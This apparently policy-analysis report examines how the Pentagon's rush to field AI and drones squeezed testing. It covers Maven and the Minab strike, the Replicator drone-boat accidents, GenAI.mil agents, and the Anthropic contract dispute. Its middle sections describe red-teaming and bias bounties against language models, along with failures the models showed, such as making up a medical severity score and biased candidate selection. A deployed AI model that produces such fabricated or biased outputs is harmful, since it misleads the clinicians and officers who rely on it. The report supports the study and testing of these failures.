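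In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had linked AI to the Minab school strike. Officials familiar with the unpublished inquiry said that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school.

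The reported findings suggest that the time saved came partly from reducing the checks that could have caught the mistake. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also drew on Bloomberg, reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, whose staff the department had cut, reviewed the Minab site. The software was not the only source of haste, because the order for an overwhelming assault had also shortened the time for checks.

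Supporters of speed can also draw on this case. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Hegseth's January order to open up the department's separate stores of data addresses that problem. Maven also improved through use, though only after the strike had killed people. Palantir added tools that re-check the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies.

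A short test might have produced the same improvement earlier. Testers could have planted a hundred outdated records among current ones, asked ordinary staff to prepare targets at wartime speed, and counted how many old records got through. The test would have taken weeks rather than years and examined how people used Maven as well as what the software could do.

The inquiry's report could show whether such a test would have helped, but the department had not released it by early December. Officials told Bloomberg in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was still under way. The House version of the next defence act would give the department 30 days after completion to send the report to the Armed Services Committee, so Hegseth could postpone that deadline by keeping the inquiry open. The Senate's draft is also meant to force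 the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Advocates who want evidence on AI and speed should ask the negotiators for a fixed deadline.

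## Seeing what happened to testing in the fast programmes

Testers could have planted outdated records among current ones to test Maven, but this takes weeks, and officials with a public deadline have a reason to skip it. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, started two efforts that show what happens to testing when the schedule comes first. Replicator aimed to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Task Force Lima studied generative AI, which GenAI.mil now offers to the whole department.

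### What Replicator promised

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She set a target of "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, in several domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. The systems had to be "attritable", or cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. She hoped to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and to show the rest of the department that it could buy new technology quickly.

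*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insider account of Replicator, since Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter. It puts the programme's cost at about $1 billion over two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the department asked to move $300 million from other fiscal 2023 accounts, secured $200 million for fiscal 2024 and requested $500 million for fiscal 2025. The first two sums may overlap, because Hicks and Sherman write that Congress took the money the department had offered to move and put it into the 2024 budget.

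The military services ran their own purchases under Replicator because Senate appropriators wanted them to keep control of buying. Replicator itself was neither an office nor a programme. The Defense Innovation Unit coordinated the purchases, and Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, held a quarterly meeting to clear obstacles.

This arrangement also divided responsibility for testing. A billion dollars across a dozen or so systems is about $80 million each, far less than a major programme costs, so the law probably did not require DOT&E to oversee most of their trials. Directive 3000.09 still required tests of the armed systems. But the plan depended on drones from different makers working together, and it is hard to find anyone outside the effort who was required to judge whether they could.

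### What arrived by August 2025

The department had delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run Replicator's first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, said that month that the unit had put thousands more on contract, and called the result "sort of, mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). Several current and former officials also told DefenseScoop (2025) that the number was in the hundreds. The department keeps the exact number secret (The Washington Times, 2025). If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the department had delivered less than half its target by the deadline.

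Hicks and Sherman say Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025, but they "cannot say for sure" whether it met the goal in August. They think it may have done so since. They add that Congress passed the fiscal 2024 budget six months late and passed no regular defence budget for fiscal 2025, so the shortfall does not prove the goal was out of reach.

The department has named only some of the systems, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 loitering munition, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and the C-100 drone from Performance Drone Works. It also chose uncrewed boats and selected seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control.

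### Which checks the schedule squeezed

Much of the time saved came from faster paperwork. The department usually takes one to two years to agree on a need and choose a system, because each office waits for the one before it. Hicks had the offices work at the same time and settle questions together on secure calls. She approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her announcement, and deliveries began the following spring. In a 2024 speech she denied that this was like building fighter jets before the design is finished.

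Some of the systems had already been tried out. Combatant commands, which run American operations in each region, proposed some they had used in pilot projects. Others came from the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a programme of joint field experiments. Nine of the first 23 projects the reserve tested in the field proved mature enough to hand to the services, so a quick field test can screen out more than half of the candidates.

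Other systems apparently weren't screened this way. The Wall Street Journal (2025), citing unnamed people, reported that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished or only a concept when officials chose them. Some of these people said that the Defense Innovation Unit had not rigorously tested drones and software before buying them. Others blamed the services for pushing to buy systems that weren't ready. Those involved generally called the effort a success.

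The Journal's account of the Switchblade shows how a deadline can lead buyers to pass up a fix for a known fault. An analysis by an Army intelligence centre suggested that the munition would be vulnerable when an enemy jammed its communications. AeroVironment said it had improved the munition extensively after years of work in Ukraine. But the Army reportedly bought the older version for Replicator because the newer models would have caused delays.

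Testing during production can work. Hicks and Sherman cite the MRAP, an armoured truck that Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed to the troops against the advice of his senior officials. GAO judged in 2009 that the department had succeeded by producing, testing and fielding the truck at the same time. Casualties were about 75% lower among troops in MRAPs than among those in Humvees. But the department had used only proven technology, and engineers already knew how armour behaves. They knew less about drones that had to cooperate out of their operator's sight. The Journal reported that drones from different makers sometimes had trouble cooperating in a 2024 Pacific exercise called Project Kahuna.

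Hicks and Sherman also wanted everyone who could delay a programme, including the testers, to share "accountability and urgency" for it. That is a good way to speed up an office that is slow with paperwork. It is riskier with testers, because a tester who shares the blame for a late drone has a reason to pass it despite doubts. Congress made DOT&E independent of acquisition officials to protect its Director from that pressure.

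### Two accidents off California

The U.S. Navy says it awarded a production contract in July 2024 for the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies. The programme's two best-known accidents happened about a year later.

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing a group of GARC drone boats out of a Californian harbour to test the software that steers them. The crews had put the engines in neutral and turned the autonomy off, according to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). One drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. The Navy ended the test early, as DefenseScoop first reported.

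In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published them in August 2025. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

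The Journal reported more problems at an August demonstration in California. A BlackSea boat drifted away after its rudder failed. A possible problem with launch tubes delayed an Anduril drone. Software on several boats misidentified objects or missed them. The software errors matter most for AI safety, because boats with these faults may one day carry weapons.

Because of its speed, Replicator did much of its testing after the purchase instead of before it. A major weapon must undergo operational testing before full production, but the Navy was already receiving dozens of GARCs a month when the accidents happened. The trials did expose faults, perhaps sooner than an ordinary programme would have, since it might still have been waiting for approvals.

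But the Navy could probably have learned as much from a few boats. If a fault occurs in one outing in 50, a hundred outings have an 87% chance of revealing it. A hundred boats can make those outings in one day, and five boats can make them in 20 days. Buying the large fleet first therefore saves less than three weeks of testing, and if the fault appears, the Navy has a hundred boats to repair instead of five. A software fix may be easy to copy to every boat, but the Journal's sources said that repeated software changes had already raised the boats' costs. However, Replicator was also meant to build up American drone makers, and an order for five boats would not have done much for them.

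Outsiders learned of these faults mainly from reporters. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment to Reuters. Hicks and Sherman defend secrecy about Replicator because China was watching closely. That is a good reason to hide which drones would go where, but a weaker one for hiding a fault between two companies' software, since other manufacturers' products might have the same fault. The department's inspector general announced an independent investigation of Replicator's systems in July 2024, and it was still under way in January 2026, some five months after the programme's deadline.

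### Who tests the drones now

The Pentagon has reorganised its drone work repeatedly since the summer of 2025. The table shows who has been in charge and who decides whether a system is ready.

| Body | Period | In charge | Who decides that a system is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | August 2023 to August 2025 | Hicks and Grady, later their successors | Each service, for the systems it bought |
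| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | From about September 2025 | Special Operations Command, then also the portfolio manager | Apparently the group's own leaders at first, now the portfolio manager |
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | From 29 June 2026 | An official who reports to Feinberg | The portfolio manager |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Due to start by 1 October 2027 | A commander not yet nominated | Undecided |

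The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the first phase of Replicator. People familiar with the move told the Journal that leaders hoped to speed up the work and concentrate on the most suitable weapons. A separate task force took over the second phase, on defence against drones. The Autonomous Warfare Group also helps CDAO test Swarm Forge, a project in the January strategy. The people developing swarms and the people who want them therefore judge the results together, and although they know the subject best, none of them gains from a bad result.

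On 29 June 2026 Hegseth gave most drone programmes to a single portfolio manager, who reports to Feinberg. The manager decides when a system moves to its next stage, and can order the services to shift money between programmes or stop any system from reaching the field, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). The portfolio includes autonomy and swarming software. The manager must also set and enforce common technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*.

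Few officials in the department have as much power to refuse a drone as the manager, who could write a minimum test into the technical standards and hold back any drone that failed it. But the manager also has to send Feinberg monthly progress reports, and Hegseth created the post because he thought the United States was fielding drones too slowly. The manager will therefore answer for both delays and failures. Supporters can fairly call that accountability, since under Replicator the services and the Defense Innovation Unit could blame each other. It works only if Feinberg gives failures as much weight as delays.

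The portfolio excludes major programmes, so DOT&E would oversee what the manager controls only if it chose to, and Hegseth's cuts have left it with fewer people to do so. The budget request for autonomous drone platforms has reached $53.6 billion, more than 50 times what Replicator was meant to cost.

Hegseth exempted the new office from hiring freezes and staff cuts and let its head hire directly, so it will lack testers only if nobody chooses to hire them. The manager also had to produce an inventory of the department's drone programmes, which DOT&E could use to pick the riskiest ones. Congressional staff should ask for a copy themselves, because every part of the department must now clear its drone plans with the manager before contacting lawmakers. The law requires DOT&E to report to Congress, so that rule should not be able to block its reports.

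Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed on 30 September, would bring the scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets early deadlines for the command, but none of those reported concerns testing. By 4 December, the planners had to send guidance to the forces and directions on robotics careers to the services. They must discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by 31 December and send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027.

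That omission matters because the Army, Navy and Air Force each have an operational test agency, and a new command has none. If it gets a service's powers to buy weapons, it will need independent testers, either its own or another organisation's. Congress could make that a condition of granting the powers, and the talks due this month are the obvious time for advocates to ask. But Congress may not have the last word, because the planners wrote that if no legislation comes, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

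### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

Task Force Lima began in the same month as Replicator, with the more cautious brief of studying where the department could use generative AI and what could go wrong. It closed in December 2024, when CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to put generative AI into use. The Cell's work led to the department's contracts with frontier laboratories.

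The change split two jobs that Lima had combined. The Cell took over fielding, while the understaffed Responsible AI Division provides policy and guidance on generative AI. Members of a study group can report that a use is too risky without hurting their own record, which is harder for people whose job is to field it. An advocate could ask CDAO which office now handles each risk Lima identified and what test covers it.

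Most staff encounter AI through GenAI.mil, which by May 2026 had one AI agent for every 20 users. Stanley told Congress that some agents search the U.S. Code and others give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". In his view, they are replacing static manuals with "dynamic, responsible tools". The platform had trained more than 30,000 people, about one user in 40.

A printed manual on the law of armed conflict gives every reader the same text, and a lawyer who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone, but an agent may answer the same question differently for two officers. Suppose an officer in a hurry asks whether she may strike a bridge that supply trucks use. The agent might confirm that the bridge is a lawful target but leave out her duty to consider the civilians crossing it. She would have no reason to notice the omission, because she used the agent to avoid reading the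 manual.

A team that checked 20 agents a day would need 3,000 working days, or about 12 years, to examine all 60,000. It could check a random sample of 300 in 15 days. If it found no serious fault, CDAO could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the agents had a fault of the kind the team could detect. As many as 600 agents could still be faulty, so the team should also examine every agent that advises on the use of force, and leave those that do low-risk work, such as filling in travel forms, until later.

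### Whether use is the best test

Defenders of both programmes argue that troops and office staff find faults that testers would miss. Stanley told Congress that the department offers industry things no private company can copy, including the ability to "test and refine systems in live environments". Some participants in the August 2025 boat demonstration told the Journal that it was a success and that mishaps are a normal part of taking risks. A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials to Reuters as "competitive and iterative".

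The drone boats support this argument. The trials exposed a fault in how two companies' products worked together, which the companies might not have found separately. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused its nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to two people familiar with the matter. So an office that gets credit for speed did hold a supplier back after a bad test. In 2026 a Navy unit used GARCs in BALTOPS, a large NATO exercise, and the boats can now do escort and surveillance work beyond their original limited role, according to Defense News (2026). Officers would not have found those uses if they had waited for a perfect boat.

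| | Replicator | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "Multiple thousands" of drones by August 2025 | Leading commercial models for three million staff |
| Delivered | Hundreds by the deadline | 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents by May 2026 |
| Where testing happens | Partly in earlier trials, largely after purchase | Largely in daily use |
| Public evidence of faults | Two accidents, and reports of weak software | No error or incident figures in Stanley's statement |

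The case for learning from use is weaker for GenAI.mil, even though it has far more users than the Navy has boats, because its failures are harder to notice. When one boat rides over another, everyone present sees it and the supplier hears about it the same day. The officer who got an incomplete answer about the bridge sees nothing wrong. Her mistake may come to light only after a strike, if at all, and investigators may not think to ask what she typed. A lack of reported failures is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for GenAI.mil than it would be for the boats.

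The location of a trial also affects how easily a fault can be contained. The Navy could close a test area and tow a faulty boat home, but GenAI.mil's trials take place in offices on real work, so a fault can end up in a contract, a medical record or a legal opinion before anyone catches it. There is a good reason to provide the portal, since staff without an official tool might paste their work into public chatbots, which would be harder to monitor, but that doesn't justify running it without checks.

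CDAO could make daily use more like a test at little cost. It already counts users and agents. It could also ask a few hundred specialists, such as military lawyers, to grade a random sample of answers in their own field every month. It could then publish how many answers were wrong and how many agents it withdrew as a result. The specialists would catch errors that ordinary users miss, and their grades would provide an error rate, which Hegseth did not ask for in Feinberg's monthly report.

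## Using outside testers and bias bounties on language models

CDAO has arranged outside testing of language models before, but none of the exercises it has described publicly gave an error rate. In 2024 it offered prizes to members of the public who found bias in a chatbot and had military clinicians try three models for medical use. It also hired the company Scale AI to build a testing framework.

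The prizes copied a practice from computer security. In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders who report flaws in its software, and the department has run them since Hack the Pentagon in 2016. To apply the idea to a language model, the organisers choose a use, recruit testers, decide what counts as a finding, score each one, and use the findings to make repairs or to write tests for the next model.

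### A contest for finding bias

The contest opened on 29 January 2024. The Responsible AI Division oversaw it, and two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran it. CDAO chose open-source chatbots as the target and offered $24,000 in prizes. It planned to finish on 27 February, although the contest's website gave 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots*. Entrants needed no coding experience, but *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), a survey of five such programmes, notes that they had to be based in the United States.

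The department generally defined AI bias broadly, to cover systematic errors that come from incorrect assumptions, but the contest organisers used a narrower legal definition. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) quotes the brief, which promised rewards for "instances of protected class bias", meaning a disproportionate effect on a group that federal law protects. Testers would therefore not have been rewarded for finding that a chatbot had invented a regulation.

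The contest's winner, securingdev, describes it in detail in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. Entrants typed prompts for invented but plausible military tasks into a chat window and reported biased answers with a button. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings advanced to a second round, in which most of the money went to the top three. He submitted 150 findings. He writes that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to pick companies whose chief executives were men with English names. When he asked it to choose a varied group of candidates for medical research, it still favoured young men.

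Scoring caused the most trouble. The organisers had no established list of bias types to work from, and they rejected some findings because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely". The two companies gave different priorities to about a dozen of one participant's findings. When he asked Bugcrowd to correct the priorities, it ruled those findings out. He had money at stake, so his complaints are not neutral evidence, but he also praised the organisers and says they took his criticism well. Anyone repeating the exercise could have two people score a sample of findings separately before the contest opens. If they often disagree, the definition of bias needs more work.

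Outside testers are cheap. If 35 people qualified, they had already produced at least 175 valid findings for less than $140 each in prize money, not counting the contractors' fees. The Pentagon's entrants had only the chat window to work with, whereas Twitter, which ran the first bias bounty in 2021, let entrants examine the code and model behind its image-cropping tool and publish what they found after a set period. Kucenko and colleagues could not establish from public information what the Pentagon's entrants were free to publish.

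CDAO promised another bounty would soon follow. In January 2025 it mentioned only one earlier exercise with a cash bounty, held in spring 2024, which may have been the first contest or the promised second one.

### Two hundred clinicians and three chatbots

In autumn 2024 CDAO tried a different group of testers under its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme, working with the department's health agencies and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and on giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. These figures appear in both OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, which reprints the department's press release, and the Military Health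 System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Both accounts come from the department, so neither independently confirms the figures.

Volunteers tested the models on fictional cases to protect patients. The organisers hid the models' names so that opinions about brands would not affect the results. That is good practice during a test, but a spokesperson also declined to name the models afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). A hospital already using one of them could not find out whether its model had a problem. The spokesperson identified only one type of fault, bias related to demographics.

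CDAO said it would turn the findings into benchmark datasets (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) and use them to evaluate future suppliers. It was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. About ten months after the announcement, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still described the study as "yet-unpublished".

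The department has since had a chance to use those benchmarks. From 31 October to 11 December 2025, the Defense Health Agency ran a limited release of an AI tool that records and analyses conversations. A tool that listens to a doctor and patient can omit or invent details, much as a note summariser can. A congressional office could ask the agency whether it ran the 2024 tests on the tool before the release, and what score it required.

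### What 800 findings can tell a buyer

The failure rate can't be calculated from the 800 findings because the department did not say how many conversations the testers had. If each of 200 people held 20 conversations, one in five produced a finding. If each held 200, the figure would be one in 50. The total may also include the same fault several times.

In a smaller medical exercise, described in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), 46 conference participants tested four models for about two hours. They worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert, and found 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful answers. One participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o reported a significant improvement. When another asked which of two patients should get a liver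 first, the model made up a severity score for one of them and used it to justify its choice. A computer scientist might have missed both errors, and a multiple-choice medical exam would probably not have revealed either.

The organisers did not record the good answers, so they could not estimate how common the bad ones were or rank the models. GPT-4o accounted for 18 of the reported failures and Llama 3 for five, but participants had preferred to use GPT-4o. When the organisers retried the prompts two to four months later, many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the model that first produced them. A buyer who relied on the original list could reject a model for a fault it no longer had.

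Volunteers also behave differently from an enemy. The conference participants assumed that users meant well, and the military clinicians simulated ordinary work. This was sensible for medicine, where most harm would come from honest questions. But an enemy could search for months and would keep quiet about any prompt that worked. The bounty hunters had more reason to be devious, but they looked for what the organisers would pay for. Scoring can also steer them away from serious faults. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, criticised Twitter for awarding more points when a harm affected more people, because this discouraged entrants from looking for harm to small groups. Similar scoring in a military bounty could discourage entrants from looking for harm to pregnant soldiers.

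### Who builds and keeps the tests

DefenseScoop (2024) reported in February of that year that Scale AI, under a one-year contract with CDAO, was to measure how well models did military jobs, such as organising the findings of after-action reports, in which units record what went right and wrong in an operation. For example, an experienced officer could list the main lessons in 50 reports, and testers could count how many a model left out, which would give a rate of omissions that a bounty would not.

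Scale AI said it would build the benchmarks into its own testing platform, and called itself the leading testing partner of frontier AI companies. The department would gain from that experience, but it would be relying on a firm that also works for the companies whose models it might have to rate poorly. CDAO could reduce the risk by owning the questions, keeping some secret from every supplier, and letting another organisation rerun the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly recommends that the department do more of the testing itself and keep a shared store of benchmarks. It also calls for red-teaming before deployment and standard safety thresholds in purchasing.

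On 7 May 2025, Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues presented *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, research that DOT&E and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had helped to fund. Twenty days later, Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E that left fewer people to turn such research into test plans.

### How one finding could change a purchase

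If an office wanted to buy a language model to help choose officers for a training course, the 2024 finding about pregnant women could affect the purchase only after someone showed that pregnancy caused the model's choices.

The contest's winner recorded the model choosing the same three of five people ten times in a row, and calculated that this would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time. The true figure is about one in a billion, because there are ten possible groups of three. But the repetition shows only that the model is consistent, since a model that always chose the three best officers would produce the same repetition.

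A stronger test changes one fact and keeps everything else the same, and he says he came to work this way. In an invented example, testers write 200 lists of five officers and run each list twice, mentioning in one version that a particular officer is pregnant. Suppose the model changes its decision about her in 40 of the 200 pairs, and mentioning the pregnancy loses her the place in 35 of them and gains her one in the other 5. If pregnancy made no difference, the changes would split about evenly, and a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a million tries. The test also measures the size of the problem, which here is a drop of 15 percentage points in her chance of selection.

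Several people would then have to act on the result.

| What has to happen | Who would do it | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test on the models for sale | CDAO or a contractor | The 2024 finding concerned an open-source model that suppliers may not be offering |
| Set the largest acceptable gap | The office buying the tool | A strict limit could exclude a favoured supplier |
| Make the test part of the competition | The contracting officer | Speed of delivery may count for more |
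| Repeat it on every new version | CDAO or the office using the tool | Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release |
| Refuse or withdraw the model | The manager who wanted it | Superiors measure how much people use the tool |

The 2024 contest did not oblige anyone to take these steps. In the announcement, which HSToday reprinted, the department said only that it "may consider" the results in its research and policy recommendations. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, had 495 hackers test its OLMo language model in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that a panel from the model's safety programme decided whether the findings required changes to the model's documentation, and paid hackers who showed that the public needed to know more about its abilities or hazards. CDAO could add a similar panel to any future exercise,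 with a deadline for replying to each valid finding and a public count of how many led to a change.

### From bias to objectivity

Much of this work could continue under Hegseth's policy as a search for errors, which the department's broad definition of bias already covers. For example, a medical model trained on records of healthy young men may give bad advice to an older woman. The contest's legal definition of bias is harder to defend under the January strategy because it is based on protected groups.

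Renaming the work does harm if testers stop reporting results by group. Suppose women over 60 are 5% of a clinic's patients, and a model answers correctly for 70% of them and for 96% of everyone else. A report that gave only the overall accuracy, almost 95%, would hide that gap.

The people who ran the 2024 exercises have kept using their skills, both inside and outside the department. Bugcrowd, which had helped CDAO classify biases by severity and develop a method for finding them, went on to offer private bias assessments to companies and government agencies. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of Humane Intelligence, co-wrote *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a model for public red-teaming of AI. Matthew Johnson, the chief of Responsible AI, led both exercises for CDAO and has stayed in the department.

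In January, Hegseth ordered CDAO to produce objectivity benchmarks by 9 April 2026. Unlike the bias findings, these benchmarks count directly in the choice of models. In the Department of War strategy, he defined objectivity only as truthful answers free of ideological "tuning", so the benchmarks' effect depends on how CDAO writes the questions.

CDAO could use the same method as the pregnancy test. It might ask a model to assess pairs of complaints that differ only in whether the official is a Republican or a Democrat, and count how often the verdicts differ. By this standard, a model that penalised pregnant officers would also be unobjective, because an irrelevant fact had changed its answer. Questions with a fixed answer key are also fair when the facts are settled. They work badly for disputed questions, such as whether women should serve in particular combat units, because the highest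 score would go to the model that agreed with whoever wrote the key. Suppliers would then have a reason to tune their models towards that person's views, which is the fault that Hegseth ordered CDAO to screen out.

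## Writing use limits into laboratory contracts

Hegseth's January order calling for objectivity benchmarks also required the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused the clause, and two federal courts then reached opposite results on the penalties.

### What the 2025 agreements contained

In the summer of 2025 CDAO signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Even the full amount is small compared with what these companies earn. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements were other transaction agreements for prototypes. OpenAI's was due to end after about a year. Anthropic's was to last two years and was meant to fit AI into work across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

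Anthropic's lawsuit also put on record how the company's limits worked. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, a list of prohibited uses. The department's version of the policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

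Anthropic had no technical means to enforce this policy. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. The department accepted the arrangement at first. While the two prohibitions were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

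### What "any lawful use" allows

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January order then made this demand a general rule and gave acquisition staff 180 days to carry it out, a period that ended on 8 July.

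Under the clause, the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the law of armed conflict still apply, and a use that breaks them is outside the contract. But the department's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, and a supplier that never sees a classified use can hardly dispute their judgment. The department's internal policies give even less protection. Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09, so the clause could later permit uses of autonomous weapons that the directive now forbids.

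### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each prohibition in emails to Michael.

He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Anthropic based this on its own training and testing, so the limit could end when better models pass better tests. On surveillance, he wrote that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law did not account for this. An analyst who may legally read one person's public posts could use a capable model to compile files on millions of people. Testing the model could not settle whether that should be legal. Anthropic also feared that Claude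 might collect more about Americans than its user had intended.

The department argued that operational decisions belong to elected leaders and the officers under them, because they answer for military operations and a supplier's executives do not. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. An officer with a few minutes to stop an attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

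Outside supporters made a similar argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objected to the uncertainty created when the military depends on a product and the supplier reserves control over its lawful uses. The law also has the advantage of being the same for every model. If four laboratories each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to remember which uses each model allowed.

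Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Before the penalties, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two jobs it thought the product unfit for, as manufacturers often do. The exceptions it offered would have given the department more freedom than the written limits did, though an exception that depends on a phone call may be of little use in combat.

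### How the talks broke down

Michael and Amodei traded draft contract language by email from December to early March. Both sides also argued publicly, Amodei in an essay and an interview with The New York Times, and Hegseth in remarks about models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no other supplier had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were contradictory, since the second would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

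Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

On 2 March Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, signed a four-page memorandum on the risk. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 3 March Hegseth made determinations under two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41, the latter part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The next morning Michael emailed Amodei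 that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft. On 5 March the department's Chief Information Officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. It said publicly that the contract allowed all lawful purposes and that its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The models would run in the cloud, where OpenAI could keep its own safety software in place and cleared employees could stay involved. OpenAI also said the contract referred to the relevant laws and policies as they stood, so later changes would not loosen the terms.

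OpenAI's limits sound much like Anthropic's, but its limit on weapons depends on existing rules. OpenAI said its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets, so a limit tied to it forbids less than Anthropic's did. But OpenAI had a contract, while Anthropic soon had none, and OpenAI can see more from its own cloud than Anthropic could see of Claude Gov. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business but was also among the people best able to judge, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a staff memo leaked in March.

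Less is public about Google's and xAI's terms. Both now supply GenAI.mil, and the department had told Anthropic that joining the platform meant accepting all lawful uses, so they have probably accepted similar language. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had raised no such concerns is further evidence of this. To find out, an advocate could ask a congressional office to request the usage terms of all the GenAI.mil contracts.

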